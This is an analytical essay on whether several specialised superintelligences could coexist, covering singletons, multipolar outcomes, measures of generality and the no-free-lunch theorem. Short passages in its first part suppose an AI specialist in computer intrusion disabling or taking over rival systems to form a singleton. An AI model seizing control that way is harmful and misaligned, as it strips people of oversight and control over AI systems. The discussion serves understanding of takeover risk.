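# Whether several specialised superintelligences could coexist without one becoming general

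## What would it mean for several specialised superintelligences to coexist?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, whose abilities far exceed those of the most gifted people. Most writers have pictured a single general system that outdoes everyone at physics, persuasion, programming and whatever else matters. Alternatively, there could be several specialised systems, each far better than human experts in its own range of subjects, with none superior in every subject or in control of the others. For instance, one might design drugs and proteins, while a second writes software and a third runs supply chains. Whether that arrangement could arise and last depends on how machines learn and how power comes to be distributed.

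### The basic terms

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the usual definition of a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A system that could outdo the best chemists, barristers, generals and experts in nearly every other field would qualify, but a program that excels only at chess would not. Without the breadth requirement, a pocket calculator would qualify, since machines have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) noted in a critique of Bostrom.

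A domain is a group of tasks that require largely the same knowledge and skill, such as protein design or software engineering. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an online reference entry on AI alignment, grades machine performance within a domain on five levels: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. Strongly superhuman means better than every human by a significant margin. The optimal level covers cases like noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful human because perfect play always ends in a draw.

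With these grades the phrase "specialised superintelligence" makes sense, although it contradicts Bostrom's wording. It means a system that is strongly superhuman, far exceeding the best human experts, in some domains but not all. In the other domains, its performance may fall anywhere on the scale. A general superintelligence far exceeds the best human experts in virtually all domains people care about. Writers disagree about the generality criterion, the rule that separates the two kinds of system. Yudkowsky required top performance across all cognitive domains, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, used large organisations of people as the yardstick.

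What it means for specialised superintelligences to coexist depends on how narrowly the domains are defined. If chess alone counts as a domain, they already coexist without trouble, and the claim that they can is true but uninteresting. The claim becomes worth disputing when the domains are as broad as software engineering or drug discovery, where a large lead brings money and influence.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allowed for looser forms, in which independent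 agents have all come to hold the same values or enforce one moral code on each other strictly enough to act in concert.

An outcome is unipolar if one superintelligent actor shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight. It would be unipolar if one laboratory's system quietly blocked every rival project, and multipolar if American, Chinese and European systems traded with one another, spied on one another and answered to no common superior. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, more simply defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. The guide also notes that predicting such a world requires working out how the agents would treat each other, a problem that hardly comes up when there is only one.

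Bostrom observed that many singletons could share a universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Coexistence is harder for several systems on one planet that can affect one another and compete for much the same chips, electricity and customers.

### Four premises

The claim that several specialised superintelligences could coexist comes down to four premises:

1. Superhuman ability arrives domain by domain.
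2. Different systems lead in different, overlapping sets of domains.
3. None of these systems goes on to cover all domains.
4. None of them gains control of the others.

Each can fail while the other three hold, and each failure leads somewhere different.

The best historical support for staggered arrival comes from games. When Bostrom surveyed game-playing programs in 2014, IBM's Watson had already beaten the two greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and bridge software had matched the best players by 2005. Poker programs were superhuman in some variants and slightly below the best humans in full-ring Texas hold 'em. Go programs had reached only the level of a very strong amateur. Bostrom guessed from their rate of improvement that they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.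 Ability therefore did arrive game by game, but Go programs caught up sooner than the trend suggested. Games also have exact rules and a clear winner, so they are weaker evidence about fields such as law or medicine.

Some domains may be impossible to master without mastering most others. Bostrom described a common view that understanding language as well as an adult is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level ability. A project that solved such a problem would have solved nearly everything else, or be close to doing so. He was writing about human-level performance, and whether the same holds for superhuman performance is an open question. If it does, a system might become strongly superhuman in one of these domains and in most others at about the same time, and the premises about coverage and arrival would both fail. The premise of staggered arrival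 could also fail by itself, because a single research advance might make many systems better than the experts within the same few months, each still only in its own set of domains.

Having several specialised superintelligences does not guarantee that different systems lead in different domains, so this is a separate premise, and one that is easy to overlook. One system could lead in every domain where machines far exceed experts, while people still handle surgery and diplomacy, say. That system would still be a specialist, though a very broad one, and its competitors would be followers. It also matters whether the systems' domains overlap. Two systems might both be far better than any mathematician, with one stronger at proofs and the other at finding good conjectures. Where their domains overlap, they can replace each other, so a customer or a government that loses access to one can use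 the other.

What a system covers at one moment doesn't show whether it will stay specialised. A system that designs drugs might add chemistry, then software, then law, until it covered nearly everything, while the other systems kept running under their own owners. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of reading guides, summarises one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting something like this, which is that different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others. He was describing minds that are faster than ours, more numerous or better in quality, not systems that only design proteins. Whether a protein-design system could build the abilities it lacks depends on exactly what it is good at.

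Finally, a system can gain control without ever becoming general. Suppose that one specialist is strongly superhuman at breaking into computers but mediocre at chemistry. It might still disable or take over every rival, including the systems that specialise in chemistry. Bostrom's paper on singletons is consistent with this. He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead could keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that its security depends on, and he named molecular nanotechnology alongside AI as a possible source of such a lead. A narrow lead can therefore be enough if it is in a field that lets a system hold back its rivals.

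A person can think each of the four premises likely and still doubt the claim, because the claim needs all of them to be true. Its probability is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises hold. If each is 80 per cent, the claim has a probability of about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each is 90 per cent, the result is about 66 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

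A claim that specialised superintelligences could coexist also needs to specify for how long. In *Paths to singleton*, an outline of possible routes to a world under one superintelligent agent, Hoffman considered a singleton overwhelmingly likely to last once it exists, whereas a multipolar world might persist or give way. If that is right, each further year gives a multipolar world another chance to end, but gives a singleton very little chance to. Specialists that coexist for eighteen months before one of them pulls ahead satisfy the four premises during that time. People who expect a general system eventually can accept this. They disagree with believers in lasting coexistence about whether anything would stop a leading specialist from acquiring the abilities it lacks or subduing the other specialists.

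### Two questions, four cases

How general the systems are and how many of them hold power are separate questions. Discussions of superintelligence often conflate them, probably because in the most familiar scenario a system becomes general and then takes over. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) contrasts a world with one dominant AI with a relatively stable balance among many AIs that compete and cooperate, and whose population might balloon as they copy themselves. This contrast is only about power, so every AI in the balance could be general. For example, a million copies of one general system, each with its own resources and aims, would make a multipolar world with no specialists. Conversely, Bostrom's democratic world republic is a singleton that requires no superintelligence.

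Taking the two questions separately gives four cases.

| Case | How general are the systems? | Who holds power? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | None is general | No system controls the others |
| One general system | One is general; specialists may still beat it in places | Open: it may dominate or share power |
| Several general systems | Two or more are general | Usually several, unless they unite or one wins |
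| Non-general singleton | None is general | One specialist, or a bloc of specialists acting as one |

The claim is true in the *specialists only* case. People may well hold the power there, since a company or a ministry can use a specialist as a tool. Those people could even answer to a single government. A world republic that licensed every system would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it would not contradict the four premises, because they concern what the systems do to one another.

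*One general system* can exist with or without surviving specialists, and the version with them is easily confused with *specialists only*. Suppose there are ten domains, and system A far exceeds human experts in all of them. System B is worse than most people at eight but beats A at protein design and chip layout. A ranking by domain would show two leaders, and both systems might have plenty of customers, but A is general, so the premise about coverage has failed. If instead A far exceeded the experts in seven domains and B in five, with two shared, they would cover all ten together but neither would do so alone. That would be a case of *specialists only*. The two cases differ in how each system compares with human experts across all ten domains, regardless of which system is best in each.

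The general system would not necessarily dominate the specialists, because they or their owners might hold enough computing power, weapons or legal authority to keep it in check. If it did dominate them all, it would be both general and a singleton, which is the familiar scenario.

With *several general systems*, the world may be highly competitive, but not because the systems are specialised. Three rival laboratories might each own a system that surpasses the best experts in nearly every field, and the balance among them would depend on similar strength or mutual deterrence. Arguments that power will stay divided often support this case as well as they support the case of specialists only, so they cannot by themselves show that specialised superintelligences could coexist without one becoming general.

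The *non-general singleton* is the least familiar of the four cases. One example is the computer-intrusion specialist that subdues its rivals. A set of specialists could also form a singleton less violently, by agreeing to a common code and enforcing it. They could then be a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense, even though no member controlled any other. The premise about control would still be literally true, but such a bloc belongs in this case because the outcome would be unipolar.

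### A short history of the idea

The older tradition defined superintelligence as general. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition covers every intellectual activity, but the explosion depends only on skill at designing machines, and much of the later argument over specialists is about that difference.

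In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on whether one AI project could race far ahead of all the others, which made the number of powers a separate question. *Superintelligence 17* describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of multipolar outcomes. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that superhuman ability across many tasks could come from a collection of bounded AI services rather than a single general agent. In 2026 Goldfeder, Wyder, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that limited resources favour specialists, and proposed judging an AI system by how fast it can learn new tasks. This shifted attention from the domains a system has mastered to those it could still learn.

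## When does a system count as general across all domains?

Whether a system counts as general depends on the criterion used. Under a coverage criterion, a system is general if it already performs at a superhuman level in virtually every domain. Under a learning criterion, it only needs to be able to reach that level quickly in any domain it has not mastered. Under a building criterion, it only needs to be able to build another system that has the coverage. The same system may therefore count as general under the learning criterion but as a specialist under the coverage criterion.

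### Three systems in five domains

Suppose there are five domains: software engineering, protein design, law, medical diagnosis and diplomacy. In each, a score of 1.0 matches the best group of human experts. This is a higher bar than the best individual, so for simplicity any score above 1.0 counts as superhuman. System A scores 3.0 in software engineering, 2.0 in protein design, 0.9 in law, 0.8 in medical diagnosis and 0.3 in diplomacy. System B scores 1.1 in all five. System C is superhuman only in protein design, but it can become superhuman in any of the other four domains within a month.

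| Criterion | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: superhuman in all five now | No, in two of five | Yes | No, in one of five |
| Mean score above 1.0 | Yes, 1.4 | Yes, 1.1 | Depends on its other scores |
| Learning: superhuman in any of the five within a month | Unknown | Yes, it already is | Yes |
| Building: can make a system that covers all five | Perhaps, if its software skill extends to AI design | Yes, by copying itself | Unknown |

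A has a much higher mean score than B, although it is worse than the best people in three of the five domains. When the scores are averaged, its 3.0 in software makes up for its 0.3 in diplomacy, but its skill in software is no use to a foreign ministry that wants help with a treaty.

B is general under the coverage criterion, which compares it only with people, but A beats it by 1.9 points in software and 0.9 in protein design. The specialist margin is the amount by which the best specialised system in a domain beats the best general one. If the margin is large, A could remain in use in those two domains long after B became general.

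Under the building criterion, which domain a system excels in matters more than how many it has mastered. If A's skill at software extends to designing and training AI systems, A might produce something like B, and it would then count as general despite its poor diplomacy. If its 3.0 were in law and its 0.3 in software, it probably could not produce such a system.

### Averages and the Legg–Hutter measure

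The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence is also a kind of average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by assumption never exceeds 1. E is the set of all computable environments that obey this limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length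 in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight, which halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Legg and Hutter justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Since an agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, they wanted agents that favour simple explanations to score higher.

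Dividing Υ by the sum of the weights would give an ordinary weighted average and leave the ranking of agents unchanged, so a very uneven agent can outscore an even one. For example, three environments with complexities of one, two and three bits have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.5, while an agent that earns half the reward in all three scores about 0.44.

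The formula handles extreme specialists well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would earn a high reward in the chess environment and little elsewhere. Chess takes many bits to describe, so the formula gives it little weight. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. They added that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

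Simplicity has no obvious connection with what people care about, however. Drug discovery gets a tiny weight if it takes a long program to describe, whatever a new medicine is worth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard showed that the measure is also biased unless one restricts the choice of machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On a machine with chess built in, for instance, chess would take only a few bits to describe, and Deep Blue would look much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and a difference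 of just 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition rather than a test. It is useful here mainly because it illustrates that a high overall score, even from a principled formula, does not show that a system is good at everything.

### Levels and profiles

A coverage criterion needs a standard for each domain and a rule for how many domains a system must meet it in. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard but leaves the rule partly open. Its Levels of AGI framework, from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by performance and breadth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who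 have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Systems are also either narrow or general, and a general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

In this scheme, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system that outperforms everybody is artificial superintelligence, or ASI. A system's rating depends on the minimum level it achieves over most tasks, so it can perform far above its rating on some of them. Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but less than 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they declined to give a figure.

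Under the framework, a system can be general at one level and narrow at another. System A scores 0.9 in law and 0.8 in diagnosis, measured against the best groups of experts in the world. Those scores could easily put it above 99 per cent of individual lawyers and doctors. If four domains out of five are enough, A would be an Exceptional AGI, although it is superhuman only in software and protein design. A specialised superintelligence might therefore be a broadly competent system that is superhuman in a few domains, rather than a single-purpose system like AlphaFold.

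The split between narrow and general is crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts an objection to it from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed five levels of generality instead of two. More levels would describe system A better than either label does, but someone would still have to draw the line between the top two levels by deciding how many domains a system may fail in and still be general.

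*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, because it could not retain what it learned from recent experience.

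The total is again an average, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying on it. A system could score 90 per cent and still have no long-term memory, which they likened to amnesia. They therefore advised publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questioned whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traced the problem to the arithmetic mean, in which strength in one ability offsets the absence of another.

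Capping each score at 1.0 ranks B above A, as it should, because A's mean falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and B's is 1.0. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so is pulled down more by low ones, also puts B ahead, by 1.10 to 1.05. But A's geometric mean is still above 1.0, the level of the best human groups, even though A falls short of them in three domains. The lowest score, 0.3 for A and 1.1 for B, is a better guide to coverage.

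*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes Hendrycks and colleagues' definition to require that a system match an educated adult across the full profile, so a single deep gap would fail it. Even on this strict reading, the profile would miss much of what matters for specialised superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a proficient adult and tests basic mental abilities, not professional knowledge. A system could score 100 per cent without knowing how to design a drug, while AlphaFold would score close to zero.

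Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds count. Language models make up for their missing memory by reading long records of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues called these "capability contortions" that give an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues held that a definition should concern what a system can accomplish, not how. A model that needs a search engine to do excellent legal work might therefore cover law by the second standard but not the first. Customers and rivals care more about results, which favours the second standard if the workarounds hold up on long and unfamiliar tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that they would on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

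Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar for coverage. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It must do this in virtually all domains of human activity, which rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. This definition, like Bostrom's, makes "specialised ASI" a contradiction in terms, but the wording doesn't affect whether several such specialists could coexist.

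### Learning instead of performing

A system might cover every domain only because its developers prepared it for each one separately. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this would not be intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given what was built into it, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is the output of that process. With unlimited training data, a developer could in principle give a system high skill at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises.

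LeCun holds a similar view. In May 2026, he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is what you do when you don't know, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues sorted the rival definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The definitions may cover all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. Legg and Hutter's measure concerns performance on anything computable. OpenAI's charter also concerns performance, but on important human tasks, since it describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues favoured learning. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" can adapt to outperform people at any task people can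 do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot.

Goldfeder and colleagues claimed that this makes progress easier to measure, because speed of adaptation is a single quantity, whereas a list of tasks keeps growing. The advantage seems smaller than they suggested. To show that a system can adapt to any human task, testers still have to choose which tasks to test, and a system that learns forty skills in a week may fail to learn another. They also didn't define what makes a task useful or specify how fast a system would have to adapt.

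They had in mind something close to entry time, the time a system needs to reach superhuman performance in a domain new to it. Chollet's efficiency is different, because a system that reaches that level in law within a month, after reading a billion documents, is fast but inefficient. Speed matters more to rivals because it determines how long they have to respond. Efficiency still affects speed where data are scarce. A system that needs ten thousand examples may enter software engineering quickly but take decades to do the same for a rare disease with only a few hundred new patients a year.

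A learning criterion also needs a time limit. System C is general if the limit is a month but a specialist if it is a week. With no limit, almost anything that can learn might qualify. The slowest domain to learn sets the minimum time for covering all of them. Suppose a system could learn 39 domains in a month each but needed six years for clinical medicine, because trials of new treatments take years. It would need at least six years to cover all 40.

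The total time a system needs to enter many domains also depends on how it learns. Forty domains at a month each take more than three years one after another, but only a month if forty copies of the system learn at once. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A system with only one copy might also lose old skills as it gains new ones. If C's protein design deteriorated whenever it studied diplomacy, C could be superhuman in any one of the five domains but never in all five at once.

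A system can enter a domain without taking the lead in it. C might spend a month on software and reach 1.1, which would beat the best people but leave A far ahead at 3.0. Overtaking A might take C much longer.

For the question of coexistence, coverage is the best test of whether a system is general on a given date. It matches the definition of a general superintelligence and doesn't depend on a forecast. Entry time then indicates how long a specialist is likely to remain one. C, for example, is a specialist today but could be general by next month.

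The building criterion is the weakest of the three as a definition. Genewein and colleagues faced a similar problem with people, who could in theory match an ASI at any task by inventing an ASI and giving it the task. They considered this clearly against the spirit of the term, and ruled it out by limiting their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. By the same reasoning, if A builds B, then B is general and A is not. What A can achieve through the tools and successors it builds may still make it more dangerous to its rivals than its own five scores indicate.

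### Are people general?

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly disputed LeCun's claim that human intelligence is not general. He wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to act well across all computable environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score on this measure. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He and Musk argued that the brain has this capacity in the same way as an idealised computer. The brain need not be good at every task to begin with, so the fact that people are bad at many things does not refute this claim.

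Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to an idealised computer, which they doubted, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argued that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their example was Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard.

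The Carlsen example shows that people have limited ability in some domains, not that they have none. It also exposes a flaw in any scale based on human performance. If 1.0 is the performance of the best human group, humanity scores 1.0 in every domain by definition and so appears equally capable in all of them. If 1.0 were instead the best performance any machine could reach, people might score well in some domains and very badly at chess, and they would look like specialists too.

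Much of the dispute is about resources. Hassabis's definition of "general" allows a learner as much time, memory and data as it needs, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues hold learners to realistic limits. With unlimited resources, almost every capable learner would count as general, so Hassabis's definition cannot separate the specialists in this debate from general systems. Under realistic limits, the time a learner needs to enter a new domain matters again, and the definition needs a deadline.

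General superintelligence also requires much less than universal intelligence. Most computable tasks interest no one, and a system could fail at nearly all of them while surpassing the best experts in medicine, law, engineering and everything else people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues argued that finite resources make true universality impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no single learning method is best for every problem). Their argument counts against definitions that require a system to be capable of anything, but it doesn't by itself show that a system must fail somewhere in the far smaller set of human domains.

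Hassabis has since described a more demanding test. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, he holds that real AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain and be capable of original thought. His "Einstein test" would give a system only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Passing would be strong evidence of originality, but it would not show that the system had the full human range, because a system that was superhuman only in physics might also pass.

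### How the list of domains can decide the answer

Every criterion so far requires an agreed list of domains, but none exists. Changing the list can change whether a system counts as general, even if its abilities stay the same.

System A is superhuman in two domains out of five, or 40 per cent. If software engineering were split into ten domains, such as databases, compilers and security, and protein design into ten more, and A were equally strong in all of them, it would be superhuman in 20 domains out of 23, or 87 per cent. It would then pass a rule that required 80 per cent. Finer divisions can also count against a system. B's score of 1.1 in law might be the average of 1.9 in drafting contracts and 0.3 in cross-examining witnesses. If those were separate domains, B would no longer be superhuman in every domain.

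Published measures differ in this way. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains from the psychological scheme behind their list. The paper condenses eight of the ten remaining domains into two broad components, one for accumulated knowledge and one for fluid reasoning. Long-term memory storage falls into the first, along with mathematics and reading. GPT-5 averages 66 per cent on the first component and 47 per cent on the second, and these averages don't show its zero for long-term memory storage.

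*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but keeps only five broad domains, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. One of the five covers sensing and movement, so a chatbot without a body loses marks there that it could not lose on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers another taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match.

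Weighting domains by importance would stop anyone from inflating a system's score by splitting one of its strengths into several domains, because those domains would share the original weight. But people would have to agree on how important each domain is. An investor might put most of the weight on software and drugs, where A excels, while a government might refuse to call a system general if it was poor at diplomacy.

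No reasonable grouping makes A superhuman at diplomacy, where it scores 0.3, so anyone who considers diplomacy essential can be confident that A is not general. B's result is much less certain, because its margin is only 0.1 and dividing the domains slightly more finely could reveal a gap in any of its five. A fair comparison would fix a list of broad domains before anyone sees the scores.

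## Why might a specialist stay ahead of a general system?

People who expect specialists to last usually argue that a system loses depth as it gains breadth. It cannot use the computing power, data or memory it devotes to law for work on proteins, so a rival that works only on proteins should do better there. If breadth reduces depth enough, no system will ever far exceed the experts in virtually every domain, and the world stays in the *specialists only* case. If the loss is small, a general system can appear and the specialist margin may shrink to nothing.

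Goldfeder and colleagues set out most of this case in a section called "Why Specialization Wins", using arguments from mathematics, machine learning, biology and economics. These vary a good deal in strength, and the mathematical one is weaker than it looks.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Imagine searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark. A search algorithm picks a point, learns its height, and uses what it has learned so far to pick the next. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, concerns algorithms of this kind that never test the same point twice. Take a finite set of points and a finite set of possible heights, and let F be the set of every function that gives each point a height. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two algorithms a and b, any number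 of steps m, any way of scoring c and any score k,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), summed over every function f in F.

Y(f, m, a) is the list of heights that algorithm a finds in m steps on the function f, and c turns that list into a score. δ equals 1 when the score is k and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which an algorithm scores k. The counts always match, so every algorithm has the same average score. With two points and two possible heights, for example, there are four functions. An algorithm that looks left first finds the lower height on its first step in two of them, and so does one that looks right first.

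A similar theorem covers learning from examples. If every way of sorting unseen cases into "yes" and "no" is equally likely, every learner will be right about them half the time on average. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, and that a system built for everything must do worse on a given task than one built for that task.

But the average covers every possible function, and nearly all of those are noise. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay from a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a coin. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row are no guide to the next flip, because a thousand heads and then a tail is as likely as 1,001 heads. With a real coin, people would bet on heads again after a run like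 that.

Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the theorem still holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling which point has which height always gives a function in the set. A set of only gentle hills fails this test, because shuffling their points makes them jagged. Few sets meet the condition. With four points and two heights, there are 16 functions and 65,535 non-empty sets of them, of which only 31 qualify by Igel and Toussaint's formula. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) found that for functions of real numbers the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

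Wolpert used a uniform average over all possible problems to prove that an algorithm does well only if it is aligned with the problems it meets. He wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he had never offered this average as a description of the world. The fact that real problems are not uniform doesn't show which algorithm is aligned with them, or that one algorithm suits them all. Anyone who expects a general system still needs evidence that a single learner can fit problems from many domains.

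Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a short program can describe much of the structure in real data, even from very different fields, and that neural networks favour simple patterns of this kind. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained a small network of a type designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial layout, so the network's built-in assumptions were wrong for them. It still predicted well, and its preference for simple solutions explained almost all of its success. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as they became more complex.

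Goldblum and colleagues also considered the common belief that an expert must choose the right method for each problem. Suppose someone tries 100 million models and keeps whichever does best on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculated that, with more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. A general system could therefore hold a large stock of specialised methods and choose among them by trial, with little risk that the chosen method would do much worse on new data.

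Wolpert complained in his paper that earlier attempts to refute the theorem by appeal to simplicity had just assumed a particular kind of world. Goldblum and colleagues made such an assumption too, but they tested it, and it held across the fields they tried. Those fields were mostly images, tables and number sequences, which are very different from diplomacy. They also acknowledged that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a nested structure.

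The theorem is also a weak argument for specialists because it compares learning methods, and the specialist and the general system may well use the same one. If both are transformers and differ only in their training data, the theorem is no reason to favour either. Goldfeder and colleagues' point about finite resources is a better argument, but there may be only a few dozen broad domains to cover, and a very large budget split among them may still leave a large share for each. Even Hassabis accepts that a finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it learns from, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A general system could specialise in the set of things people care about.

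### How a general learner catches up

A coin-flipping example shows how a specialist can lose its lead. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and a specialised predictor has this figure built in. A more general predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 per cent and does worse than the specialist on the early flips. After 73 heads and 27 tails, its estimate is 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent, and the difference hardly matters. If someone then swaps in a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the general predictor adjusts its estimate as it sees more flips, while the specialist's estimate stays at 73 per cent.

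MIRI used this example to rank predictors by generality. People rank above Laplace's rule because they also notice patterns such as head, tail, tail, head, tail, tail. The important factor for specialists is how long the general learner takes to catch up. Built-in knowledge is most useful when evidence is scarce or early mistakes do serious harm, as with a rare disease, and least useful when a rival can collect a million examples overnight.

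Genewein and colleagues compared specialised algorithms with AIXI, the theoretical agent that earns the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. They accept that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on one benchmark or a few. Their example is a large transformer, which most people today would call general. But as the set of benchmarks grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually overtake the specialised algorithm, provided that AIXI has seen the same training data.

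This result is weaker support for general systems than it sounds. Nobody can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement. The guarantee also concerns average performance, and Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Suppose a protein specialist scores 0.9 on proteins and 0.1 on law, a legal specialist scores the reverse, and a universal learner scores 0.8 on both. The universal learner has the highest average, 0.8 against 0.5, but each specialist still beats it in its own field.

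### Negative transfer and limited capacity

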